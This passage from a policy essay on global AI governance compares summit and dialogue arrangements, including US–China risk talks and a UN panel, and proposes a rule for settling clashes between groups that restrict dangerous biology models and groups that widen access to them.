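The United States and China have taken the opposite approach, with bilateral talks that concentrate on risk. They are setting up an AI hotline, according to a Berliner Zeitung headline, and their officials have promised further discussions. Unofficial talks began earlier. ITU describes meetings where American and Chinese experts used simulations and tabletop exercises to work out how the two countries might handle an emergency. Diplomats call these "Track 2" talks because the participants don't represent their governments. The term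 is unrelated to Track 2 in the Oxford memo.

A hotline between two governments doesn't need to cover AI's benefits. If an AI agent from one country is attacking the other's power grid, officials need to know who can stop it. But everyone else has to trust the two governments, and a dispute over something else can end the talks at any time. If the governments also agreed to restrict models with advanced skill in biology, a vaccine researcher in Senegal might find out only when she lost access to one.

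### When one group's promise breaks the other's

All these arrangements protect at least one of the subjects, but they say less about what to do when the two collide.

| Arrangement | Who attends | Who sets the agenda | Who follows up | Who settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track model (proposed) | Leading AI countries on risks; more countries on benefits | Track 1 members on risks; the host on benefits | A small core team and meetings between summits | The host, which has the final say over deliverables |
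| Bridgetown | Governments, companies and experts, with both subjects on one day | The UN and Barbados | The UN, at later meetings | Nobody |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Forty scientists; all UN members and other groups | The General Assembly | Annual panel report and co-chairs' summary | Nobody, though the panel can supply evidence |
| Geneva with AI for Good | Mainly ministers at the summit; open attendance at AI for Good | Switzerland for the summit; the ITU and partners for AI for Good | Not yet settled | The host, for the summit only |
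| European Union | European governments, officials and companies | The presidency for summits; legislators for the AI Act | The Commission, for legal duties | Legislators and courts |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Both | Both, largely in private | Both must agree |

Separate groups may not notice when their agreements conflict. Suppose Track 1 agrees to restrict the strongest biology models to researchers the developers have vetted, while Track 2 separately agrees to equip ten laboratories in Africa and South Asia with the same models. Both groups keep their promises. The laboratories receive their computers, but half of the staff then fail the vetting because the developers have never heard of their institutes.

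Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in a video message shown in Bridgetown that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that its spread in the global south needed to speed up, according to dpa-AFX. Companies could address both concerns by, for instance, delaying their most dangerous models and spreading the safe ones faster. But somebody has to decide which models are safe, and people at a roundtable on access will tend to draw the line differently from people at a roundtable on risk.

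A simple procedure would make the two groups deal with each other. Each group could send the other any draft that affects the recipient's work and allow a month for a written reply. In the example, the laboratory directors would point out that the vetting rules favour famous universities, and Track 1 would have to change the rules or explain publicly why it had not. If the disagreement was about facts, such as how much a certain model would help an attacker, the UN panel could write a short note on the evidence before anyone decided.

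Some disagreements would remain, so the groups would also need a rule for restrictions that are still in dispute. A reasonable compromise would let Track 1 impose an urgent restriction at once but make it expire after a year unless the members renewed it with published reasons. If every restriction had to wait for agreement, people who wanted access could block a safety measure by refusing to settle, while permanent restrictions would give those who worried about risk no reason to listen to the laboratories. Under the compromise, the laboratories in Africa and South Asia could still lose a year's work, which is a serious setback, but they would know when they could next object and who would have to answer them.
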